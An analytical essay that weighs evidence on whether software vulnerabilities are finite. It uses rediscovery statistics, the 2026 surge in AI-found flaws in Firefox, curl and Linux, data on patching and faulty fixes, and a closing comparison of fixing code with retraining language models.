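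Comparisons between products have the same weakness. Firefox had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD at a similar age, but far more people use Firefox, and its developers pay rewards for reported flaws. Within OpenBSD, the code added in version 2.4 had nearly four times as many reported vulnerabilities per line as the code in version 2.3. Ozment and Schechter suspected that the new security features in version 2.4 were part of the reason, because such features attract people looking for flaws.

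Skill matters as well as hours, because a new technique can expose flaws that earlier searchers had almost no chance of finding. Software that seems to have few flaws left when people search it with one method can still have many that another method would find. From about 2016, open-source developers made wide use of modern fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected these tools to find many old memory errors in Linux and then catch new ones quickly, so that average lifetimes would jump and then drop, but they saw neither change. Fuzzers found a batch of flaws in Linux's USB drivers in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different fuzzing method later found more in versions that people had already fuzzed extensively. Two of those USB flaws were more than 13 years old.

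Before the OpenBSD study, Schechter had proposed a way around the problem: a market in which companies would pay for new vulnerabilities. The price would approximate the cost of the labour needed to find one, so a rising price would show that flaws were getting scarcer or better hidden. By 2006 several organisations were buying vulnerabilities, but they didn't share their prices.

The evidence from before AI search therefore only partly supports premise 1. In OpenBSD, where developers searched carefully and much of the code stayed the same, reports of old flaws fell by about half in under four years. Nobody had shown a comparable fall for a whole product that was still growing, and the Debian studies found none even where the code was nearly frozen. Patel may be right that bugs in Linux have become much harder to find, but these studies can't confirm it because none recorded how much work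 it took to find a bug. In 2026, AI brought a sudden, large increase in searching power, which is a much better test of how many flaws remained in old code.

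## How often two searchers find the same flaw

Rediscovery occurs when a second party independently finds the same flaw. It can be used to estimate how many flaws remain, even when no one has recorded how much effort went into the search. If two people search a program separately and keep finding the same flaws, it may not have many others. Rediscovery also determines how much protection a fix provides because, as Rescorla argued, fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents no attack.

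### Estimating the stock from the overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, putting them back, and checking what share of a later catch carries marks. The method is called capture–recapture, and it works for flaws too. Suppose a program has N flaws and a company's testers find n1 of them. An attacker who searches separately, and is equally likely to find any flaw, will find n2 flaws, of which a share of about n1/N will also be on the company's list. If m flaws are on both lists, then m/n2 ≈ n1/N, and so

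N ≈ n1·n2/m

If the testers find 100 flaws and the attacker finds 80, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 8 = 1,000 flaws. Together they have found 172, which leaves about 828 undiscovered. This estimate is rough because, in a program with 1,000 flaws, chance could easily put the overlap anywhere from 3 to 13, and the estimate from about 600 to 2,700.

If the company fixes every flaw on its list, the attacker loses only the 8 flaws that both found, or 10% of its 80, and still has 72.

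Some flaws are easier to find than others. If the testers find flaw i with probability ai and the attacker finds it with probability bi, the expected overlap is the sum of ai·bi over all the flaws. When the same flaws are easy for both to find, the overlap is larger than the simple formula assumes, so the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high when the testers and the attacker are good at finding different flaws.

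The table applies the formula to three programs, each with 1,000 flaws, of which the testers find 100 and the attacker finds 80. In the program with easy flaws, the testers find 55% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, and the attacker finds 44% and 4%. In the program with specialists, half the flaws are memory errors and half are mistakes in access rules. The testers find 90 memory errors and 10 access mistakes, while the attacker finds 8 and 72.

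| Program | Expected overlap | Estimated stock | Share of the attacker's flaws that the company fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws equally easy to find | 8 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones | 26 | about 310 | 33% |
| Testers and attacker specialise | 2.9 | about 2,800 | 4% |

If two searchers use the same tool, it distorts the estimate in the same direction as easy flaws do, because both can easily find the flaws it detects well. The estimate leaves out flaws that neither searcher's methods could find.

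The protection figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on why the lists overlap. A company that searches the way its attacker does will badly underestimate how many flaws remain, but its fixes will remove more of the flaws that attacker could use.

### Two studies from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, examines a private collection of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no public fix. A research group had found or bought them between 2002 and 2016 and built 207 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a vulnerability. Outsiders typically found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the collection over 90 days and 5.76% over a year. Over the whole 14 years, they found and disclosed about 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before someone else made its flaw public, though a quarter lasted about 18 months or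 less.

The average life of 6.9 years implies a higher yearly rate than the reported 5.7%. Ablon and Bogart calculated the average life from a model in which the risk of disclosure is constant, and that model implies that outsiders find about 13% of the flaws in a year. The gap is probably there because they counted differently for each figure. The yearly rate is a median across years, so a few years with unusually many disclosures hardly affect it, and it covers exploits whose status was unknown or which a rewrite of the software had disabled. For the average life, they used only 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and whose flaws were clearly still secret or clearly public. The 5.7% rate is therefore probably a low estimate, even for this collection.

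*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to a software developer. Of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, but that figure rests on two duplicates among 57 flaws.

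Those figures come from the revised version of October 2017. In July the same researchers had reported that 15% to 20% of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities were rediscovered within a year. They had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had mistakenly trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. They also withdrew the claim about the government's flaws, because nobody outside the government knew what those flaws were like.

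The corrected Chrome rate still varied, from 6.2% in slides that Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented at the Black Hat security conference that summer to 10.8% in the October paper. The rate depends heavily on which discoveries count as independent. The October figure includes flaws that both Google's testing system and an outsider found, even if they used the same kind of tool. Herr and colleagues argued that these flaws should count because criminals can use those tools too. That is reasonable for measuring protection, but it makes the rate less suitable for estimating the stock of flaws.

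The Harvard rates could also be too low because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the fix. The records are incomplete too. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

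RAND's 5.7% and Harvard's 12.7% therefore measure different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds a flaw that a skilled team has kept for its own use, while Herr and colleagues measured how often someone reports a flaw that another person has already reported. Many of the people in the Harvard data were looking at the same popular products, sometimes for rewards, and some followed each other's leads. Several of the Android duplicates, for example, involved the code behind Stagefright, a bug that had become famous in 2015. Severity may also affect the rate of duplicates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told the Harvard researchers that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

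The RAND figure is more relevant to whether a fix will stop a capable government. Neither figure covers flaws that criminals find and keep secret.

### Sparse or dense

A rediscovery rate alone isn't enough to estimate how many flaws exist. If outsiders find 5.76% of a representative collection of flaws in a year, they are finding about 5.76% of all such flaws. The total is then about 1,700 if they find 100 flaws a year, and about 17,000 if they find 1,000.

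Security specialists have long disagreed about which kind of number is right. According to Ablon and Bogart, Bruce Schneier (later one of the Harvard researchers) argued in 2014 that vulnerabilities are plentiful, while Dan Geer argued that they are sparse enough for the US government to corner the market in them. Buying up flaws and fixing them makes sense only if the supply can run out.

Low rediscovery is consistent with Geer's side as well as Schneier's. Suppose two searches of a program overlap by 1%, so that each covers about 1% of the program's flaws. Each search might have found 100 flaws out of 10,000, or one out of 100 that are all very hard to find. Fixing one flaw is equally unlikely to block any particular attacker in either case. But if there are only 100 flaws, each fix removes a hundredth of them, rather than a ten-thousandth, so persistent repair could eventually remove them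 all. Ablon and Bogart drew the same distinction and added that flaws could be both numerous and hard to find.

They also thought specialisation might explain the low overlap. People who build exploits for private use may look for different flaws from people who publish their discoveries, and automatic testing often finds different flaws from reading the code. If so, the RAND rate makes the stock look larger than it is.

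### When everyone uses the same AI tools

In 2026, different people were reporting the same bugs to the Linux kernel's private security list every day. Willy Tarreau, who works on the list, said this had never happened before, in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Tarreau said that reports rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, and that most were correct. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complained of "enormous duplication", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*.

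Even if the searchers were independent, so much overlap could come from more searching rather than from the kernel running out of flaws, because the number of possible pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of reports. Suppose that each report picks one of 1,000 flaws at random, and that developers notice a duplicate if both reports arrive in the same month. Ten reports a month would produce a matching pair about once every two years. With the same 1,000 flaws, 210 reports a month would produce about 22 matching pairs every month.

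The kernel's developers now tell people, in their reporting guide *security bugs*, to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Extra volume doesn't explain this timing, because if reports arrived at random over a month, two reports of the same bug would be less than a day apart only about 7% of the time. Same-day discovery suggests that people are running similar tools on the same code at the same time. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, gave this explanation for the duplicates at curl, the widely used data-transfer program he leads.

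These are developers' impressions, but experiments have measured how similar AI searches are. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI models look for bugs of all kinds in 20 programs as they stood on 1 January 2025, then compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the programs' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best run found 20.8% of those bugs. Most of the models' other findings were also real bugs, but the maintainers had not fixed them.

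Capture–recapture estimates of the total number of bugs in these data differ about sevenfold, depending on which two searchers are compared. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, reported about 2,774 bugs in a run, and another run repeated 57% of them on average. Treating the two runs as independent searches gives an estimated total of about 4,900 bugs. But Luna found only 7.6% of the maintainers' bugs, and treating the maintainers as the second searcher gives about 36,500. Discarding Luna's false findings would lower both estimates but leave them far apart.

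The smaller estimate is almost certainly too low, because runs of one model miss the same kinds of errors. The larger one may be too high, because the maintainers and the models tend to find different kinds. Models reported more errors visible in the code itself, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed cases where a program failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support.

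Searches that use different companies' models aren't independent either. When all nine Luna runs found one of the maintainers' bugs, other models found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when none of the nine did. Paina and colleagues found that the results of repeated runs fit a statistical model with a stable core of bugs that most runs find and an unlimited supply of rare ones. Searchers can therefore keep finding the same core bugs while the total number of distinct bugs found continues to rise.

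*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 known vulnerabilities. The researchers work for AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and AISLE's own system had discovered all 95. Each model made four attempts at every vulnerability, with the relevant files pointed out to it. When the models were also given a short briefing on the code, 21 of the vulnerabilities were found by all ten models and 11 by none. If the vulnerabilities had been equally hard and the models independent, the models' individual scores would imply about 0.2 vulnerabilities found by all ten and 0.03 found by none.

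The difficulty of the code explains part of this. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C. The models also had the same instructions and procedure for checking results, which would make their searches more alike. An estimate based only on what these models found would have left out the 11 flaws they all missed, which AISLE's AI system had already found.

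So the rise in duplicates is much better evidence of heavy searching with similar tools than of fewer remaining flaws. To find out whether flaws are running out, developers would have to run the same tool with the same effort on successive versions of a program and see whether it found fewer new ones. Stenberg's remark that new findings at curl tend to be less serious is a better hint that flaws are running out than the duplicates, though a tool that reports every small mistake could produce the same pattern.

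The similarity makes fixes more valuable against attackers who use the same tools. If a company fixed every bug found in one Luna run, an attacker who ran Luna once would find about 57% fewer bugs. But the attacker could run it again to find rarer bugs, or switch to a stronger model. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six bugs linked to Mythos, an Anthropic model, and gave each model three attempts per bug. GPT-5.5 found the right bug in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. GPT-5.5's five successes covered three of the six bugs. Six bugs are too few for a reliable rate, but a company that relied on GPT-5.5 would have missed three bugs that an attacker with Mythos could have found, and one that relied on Claude Opus 4.7 would have missed five.

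## What happened when AI began searching old code

The Firefox browser, the data-transfer program curl and the Linux kernel are among the most heavily used and carefully checked programs in the world. Developers and outside researchers had spent decades reading, testing and fuzzing their code. If patching ever exhausts a program's supply of vulnerabilities, it should have done so in these programs. In 2026, within a few months, AI models made searching for vulnerabilities far less work. A very large jump in discoveries over so short a time would mean that many of the flaws were already there, because too little new code could have been added to explain it.

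### Firefox's 423 fixes in one month

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in 2025. The number rose to 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to counts in Willison's (2026) note on Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The April total was more than the previous fifteen months combined.

The surge began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used the model to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code and found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

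Mozilla then built a system in which a model searches a particular file and has to back up each suspected bug with a test that triggers it. The tests screened out the kind of false alarms that had made earlier experiments with AI impractical. With Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use, Mozilla found another 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla bases these ratings on how the program crashes, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over a computer with that bug alone. Attackers usually have to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection.

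One of the bugs had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. A third appears when a web page adds more than 65,535 rows to a table that has an unusual setting. A very short test triggers it, but fuzzers had missed it for years.

The jump from 22 to 271 is a poor measure of how much better Mythos is than Opus, because Mozilla had also improved the system around the model. More bugs were also coming from other kinds of search. Of April's 423 bugs, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found roughly 37 with techniques such as fuzzing. Those roughly 78 bugs are more than three times the monthly average from all sources in 2025, although some of the outsiders were probably using AI too.

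### Whether the defects are finite

Mozilla concluded in its April announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, that "the defects are finite" and that developers would finally be able to find them all. Mythos seemed able to find every kind of bug that the best human researchers find, and it had found none that they couldn't have found. Mozilla doubted that future models would uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability, because people had designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it. It accepted that this could change if AI writes so much of the code that people no longer understand it.

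Mozilla is right that a finite program can have only so many flaws, but its evidence about the kinds of bug that exist doesn't settle the dispute over how many are left. A bug is also much easier to understand after someone has pointed it out than to find in a huge program. Experts could have found each of the 271 bugs, but they hadn't. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, though it was pleased with the trajectory.

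Serious flaws kept turning up in Firefox after April, which suggests that April's work had not found nearly all of them. Firefox 159, which Mozilla released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's Japanese report *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In early November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research that had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Some of the 81 may be among the 108. The model also helped OpenAI show that 30 known Firefox bugs were more serious than people had thought, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

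These figures are hard to compare with April's because Mozilla has changed how it counts. It used to group memory errors it had found internally under a single number in the CVE catalogue, and in Firefox 150 three CVE numbers covered 316 bugs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) announced the change and warned that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Firefox 150 fixed about twice as many bugs as Firefox 159, but Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, so each one covers fewer weeks of searching.

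The 81 flaws OpenAI found are the best evidence that many remained, because OpenAI searched Firefox after Mozilla had been scanning it with AI for months. But 81 is less than half of the 180 high-severity flaws in the Mythos batch, even though GPT-6 Cyber is a newer model. Serious flaws may be starting to get scarcer, or OpenAI may have searched less of the browser or spent less on the search. Some of the 81 may also be in code that Mozilla wrote after April.

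Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that rewards hackers for breaking into popular products, offers a better hint of scarcity. Two days before the contest, Mozilla patched a flaw that researchers had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If the patch was the reason, several teams had been relying on the same flaw. Firefox could then have had hundreds of bugs but only a few that skilled people knew how to turn into a complete attack. Mozilla's hundreds of recent fixes may also have removed other flaws the teams needed.

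### The age of curl's flaws

*Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) proposed a different way to look for depletion. If the new tools can find nearly every flaw, the old flaws will soon be gone, and people will find only those that programmers added recently. The age of newly reported vulnerabilities should then fall towards zero, and the number of bugs fixed should also fall.

The age test avoids the main weakness of the OpenBSD and Debian studies, which had no record of how hard people searched for flaws. Doubling the search effort should roughly double the number of both old and new flaws found, so their average age shouldn't change much.

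In *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl's vulnerabilities had existed for a median of about six years, and a mean of about eight, when people reported them. By the end of April 2026, neither the ages nor the rate of bug fixes had started to fall. He concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but warned that a single project is weak evidence.

It was also too early to expect the age of discovered flaws to fall much. Suppose a program has 100 old flaws with an average age of ten years, and each year searchers find half of those that remain. Programmers add ten new flaws a year, which searchers find at an average age of six months. In the first year, the flaws found have an average age of 8.4 years. In the fourth year the average is still 5.3, even though 87.5% of the old flaws are gone by the start of that year, because the few old flaws still being found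 have grown older. The median age stays at ten years or more through the third year, then drops to about six months in the fourth.

The test can also mislead in the other direction. If developers use AI to catch mistakes before a release, those mistakes never enter the record, and the average age of the flaws that do goes up even as the program gets safer.

### From one flaw in May to 81 by November

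In May 2026 a third party ran Mythos on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results. The report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, according to SecurityWeek. Only one was real, and its severity was low. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools, and he called the hype around it "primarily marketing", as Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* reported. The earlier tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*.

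Curl had many more vulnerabilities than that scan suggested. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 in 2026, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, written after curl enrolled in an Anthropic scanning service. The previous annual record was 24, in 2016, and in April Stenberg had expected about 50. One of the 81, also found by Anthropic, was serious enough for the project to bring its October release forward. Curl had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

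| curl release | Days since the previous release | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0, April 2026 | 49 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 8.23.0, October 2026 | 42 | 22 | 3.7 |
| 8.24.0, due 9 December 2026 | 56 | 19 pending | 2.4 |

The project had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the lower rate for the December release may not mark the start of a decline. Stenberg and his colleagues now reject more of the far-fetched cases that they would once have rated low severity. On 5 November Anthropic sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch. They confirmed five, or 11%, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and the remaining claim was wrong. In the spring, they had confirmed 15% to 16% of reports. At that rate the batch would have contained about seven vulnerabilities instead of five, a difference too small to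 show much about how many are left.

Later in November there was a quieter week, with eight new reports and no confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 21 November 2026. This is also weak evidence of depletion, because if each report had a 15% chance of being a real vulnerability, there would be about a 27% chance that none of the eight was real. Two weeks later Anthropic sent another 25 findings, all of which it rated low. The project put off assessing them until after the December release, according to Stenberg's email of 5 December, so they aren't in the table.

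Stenberg also complained that AI tools find strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and bugs that no user has ever run into. An AI model that reads code can find a bug even if it would rarely cause a failure. Fixing hundreds of such bugs may therefore leave attackers with fewer to exploit while barely changing how often curl fails for everyone else. The October flaw suggests that the remaining bugs may not all be trivial.

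### More flaws in Linux with each change of method

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described how he and his undergraduate students had searched the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities. They compared their results with a press report that Mythos had found 479 there. Using older OpenAI GPT models, they found about 300, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*. They thought Mythos had done better because of its workflow, the series of steps a model follows in a search. When they gave three GPT models similar workflows, the total rose to about 600. After they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, it reached about 1,000.

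These numbers are less solid than Mozilla's, because the team was finding flaws faster than it could write them up with proposed fixes. Still, the same kernel appeared to have 300 or 1,000 flaws to find, depending on how the students set up and trained the models. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's models also found a 23-year-old memory error in the kernel of OpenBSD, the system in which Ozment and Schechter had found signs that flaws were running out.

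Better models can also make more known flaws dangerous. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 already known Linux vulnerabilities and written working exploits for 948 of them. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had managed 166 with the same setup. A bug that nobody can exploit this year may be exploitable next year, so attackers can gain usable vulnerabilities even if programmers add no new flaws.

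Public disclosures also rose sharply. In July the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, according to Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in*, which said AI tools had probably found them. Microsoft's monthly patches covered 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, though only 208 of June's were in Microsoft's own products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery. These totals are good evidence that people are searching more effectively, but they can't show whether flaws are running out.

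### Why a better method starts the curve again

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk showed why a single search method yields diminishing returns. They analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time a fuzzer needed to find bugs it could already reach, but each additional bug found in the same time could require another doubling.

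If one machine finds 20 bugs in a day and each doubling of the number of machines adds one more, two machines find 21, four find 22, and finding 30 takes 1,024 machines. Finding 40 takes about a million. Returns diminish because a fuzzer tries inputs more or less at random, so it finds the easy bugs early and then spends nearly all its time on inputs that reveal nothing new. The pattern is closely related to Brady and colleagues' 1/t rule for failure rates.

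But how rare a flaw is depends on the search method. A fuzzer that changes web pages at random will almost never produce a table with more than 65,535 rows and exactly the right setting. A model that reads the code can detect that the program stores the row count in too little space, and write the test directly. After years of use, fuzzers were finding few new bugs per hour of searching, while AI models, as a new method, found many at first.

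Paina and colleagues showed that repeated runs of a model keep finding the same core of bugs, so the new curve should flatten too. Developers who rely on one model will see its findings dwindle, but the decline won't tell them whether the program is nearly clean or the model has found most of what it can. Curl's May scan shows how misleading one disappointing search can be.

Bruce Schneier writes in Schneier on Security that he expects later models to be more capable than Mythos, but he also expects AI to write more secure software and thinks defenders will have the advantage in the end. For that to happen, each more capable model has to find fewer serious flaws than the one before, and programmers have to add new ones more slowly. The drop from 180 high-severity flaws in Firefox to 81 is consistent with this. To test it properly, Mozilla would have to run each new model with the same budget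 on the same old code, after fixing everything that earlier models had found.

Mozilla also made a change that doesn't depend on finding every flaw. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer, several times by tampering with the templates that more privileged code uses to build its objects. Mozilla froze those templates by default instead of fixing each escape separately. Its engineers later saw in the logs of their AI searches that models had tried this route many times and failed. Anderson had recommended removing whole classes of bugs in this way. The protection should hold against a stronger model as long as the barrier itself has no flaw.

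## What a fix does in code and in a trained model

Finding a flaw makes people safer only after someone reports it and a developer confirms it, writes and releases a correct patch, and gets the patch onto users' machines. Premise 3 holds only if people carry out these steps, and premise 4 holds only if the patch does less damage than it repairs.

### From report to patch

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared programmes that report vulnerabilities to software developers. The share of reports that led to a fix varied greatly.

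| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, Google's security researchers, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| syzbot, automatic testing of Linux, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reports that a security firm had reviewed | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, reports it sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

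Big Sleep and Project Zero send small numbers of selected reports, while syzbot and Anthropic send them in bulk. Developers may yet fix many of Anthropic's reports, and some probably don't deserve a fix, as Stenberg found at curl. But syzbot's figures end in 2023, so developers were leaving most bulk reports unfixed well before the AI surge.

The time developers take to fix the flaws they do fix has changed little since 2016. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports vulnerabilities to companies and gives them 120 days to respond, has recorded a median fix time of between 96 and 119 days in every year since then. In the latest six weeks the median was 148 days, though from only 28 cases. These medians exclude unfixed flaws, so they would hardly change if neglected reports were piling up.

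Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain why cheap discovery may not produce many more fixes. They calculate the cost per accepted fix, which includes generating candidate reports, checking them, preparing patches, and reviewing and shipping the result. Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 candidates at $10 each, and someone spends an hour checking each one at $100 an hour. If 200 are real and each takes ten more hours to patch and review at the same rate, the total is $310,000, or $1,550 per fix. Making the AI search free would save only $50 per fix. AI can also do some of the checking and patching, but the project's maintainers still have to decide whether to accept each change.

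### Fixes that are themselves wrong

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) studied post-release fixes to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong in ways that affected users. Of the wrong fixes examined, 43% led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Lbath and colleagues cite another study, in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

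Premise 4 can hold even with error rates like these. If every fix removes its target but one in five also adds a new flaw, a net reduction of 100 flaws takes 125 fixes instead of 100. The effect on the failure rate can be much worse. If a fix for one of Adams's 5,000-year faults has a 15% chance of adding a fault that causes a failure every ten years, it adds on average 75 times as much to the failure rate as it removes. Many of the bugs that AI found in 2026 had never caused a problem for a user, so this trade-off now comes up often. A vulnerability may still be worth fixing, because an attacker would trigger it on purpose.

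A wrong fix can differ only slightly from a right one. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) describes a flaw that let people reach restricted folders by putting dots in a web address. The correct patch checks the finished address. A patch that applies the same check to the name of a parameter still resembles a fix but leaves the flaw open.

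AI now writes patches as well. In an older test that Garg and Degiovanni cite, automatic repair tools produced testable patches for about 20% of real vulnerabilities, and fewer than half of those patches worked. The 2026 results in Lbath and colleagues' review are far better, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixing 81% to 84% of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark. OpenAI reported that it rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, an AI system that finds and patches flaws for partner organisations. That rate isn't comparable with Yin and colleagues' figures, because engineers roll back a patch when they notice that it has broken something, and a patch that fails to close the vulnerability can stay in place unnoticed. Using a second AI to check the patches helps only partly, since on another benchmark an AI judge's verdicts matched a careful human reader's about 85% of the time.

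### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and Apple within six days. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quoted Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security as saying that organisations were putting emergency patches into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

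The official explanations fit this theory only loosely. Microsoft blamed the outage on a July update to the servers that direct traffic to its email service (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The update had passed load tests, but Microsoft had run them mostly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was milder. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months. On 12 November, maintenance had reduced capacity when traffic from Teams moved to the same servers and North American use reached its daily peak. Microsoft (2026) wrote in its final report that the servers could normally have handled this combination. Within two hours, more than 80% of them had stopped responding. Engineers couldn't quickly undo the faulty change in the usual way because it was months old.

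This regression is a good example of a flaw that takes months of ordinary use to reveal. But the change had passed its tests and run for three months, so it is poor evidence about rushed patches. Apple blamed a faulty internal update. The air traffic failure involved unstable old equipment and a site where a contractor had been installing a router (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). Chase's spokesman blamed a bug in a hardware system and did not mention a patch (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*).

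The timing isn't strong evidence of a common cause either. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about broken services, told Gioino that it sees a little more than one large outage a week, and that outages have become rarer since about 2022. If large outages happened independently at a rate of 1.1 a week, four or more would still fall in the same week about every nine months. Faulty updates caused some of November's damage, but these four outages don't show that the surge in patching has made failures more common.

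### When users have not installed the patch

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which was Rescorla's objection to disclosure. In open-source software, the fix may be visible in the public code before users can install it. Anthropic found a median gap of 19 days between the two for a set of Firefox patches, and Mozilla has since moved to roughly weekly updates. Epoch AI, a research institute, concluded in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (October 2026) that AI models anyone can download are now capable enough to make this gap dangerous for people who haven't updated.

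Many people are slow to update. Companies can take more than six months to get a patch for desktop software onto 90% of their machines, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. Lbath and colleagues found no sign so far that real attacks are coming sooner after disclosure. Among vulnerabilities that a US government agency listed as exploited within 90 days of disclosure, the median time to listing had stayed between two and five days since 2022.

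Combining these rates gives a rough estimate of how much protection reaches users. Suppose finders send developers 100 genuine flaws in bulk, and the developers fix 25. If 7% of the fixes are incomplete and 90% of machines have them after six months, users get the benefit of about 21 complete fixes. If the developers had fixed 94 of the flaws, the figure would be about 79. The rates come from different kinds of software, but they suggest that far more protection is lost because flaws go unpatched than because patches are incomplete or installed slowly.

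A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update every user at once. Its difficulty is with the repair itself.

### Why a trained model is harder to repair

A programmer who finds a check on the wrong variable can correct that check without changing the rest of the program. A language model calculates each word of an answer from billions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted together. The same weights help produce answers on other subjects, so developers usually can't correct one mistake without affecting other answers.

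In the reliability formulas, fixing flaw i removes its rate λi from the sum and leaves the other rates unchanged. Retraining a model is more like multiplying every rate by a different factor, which is small for the reported failure, close to 1 for most others and above 1 for some. Suppose retraining prevents 90% of the cases of a failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000, but adds 2% to the rate of another failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000. It then prevents 0.9 failures and causes two more in every 100,000 conversations.

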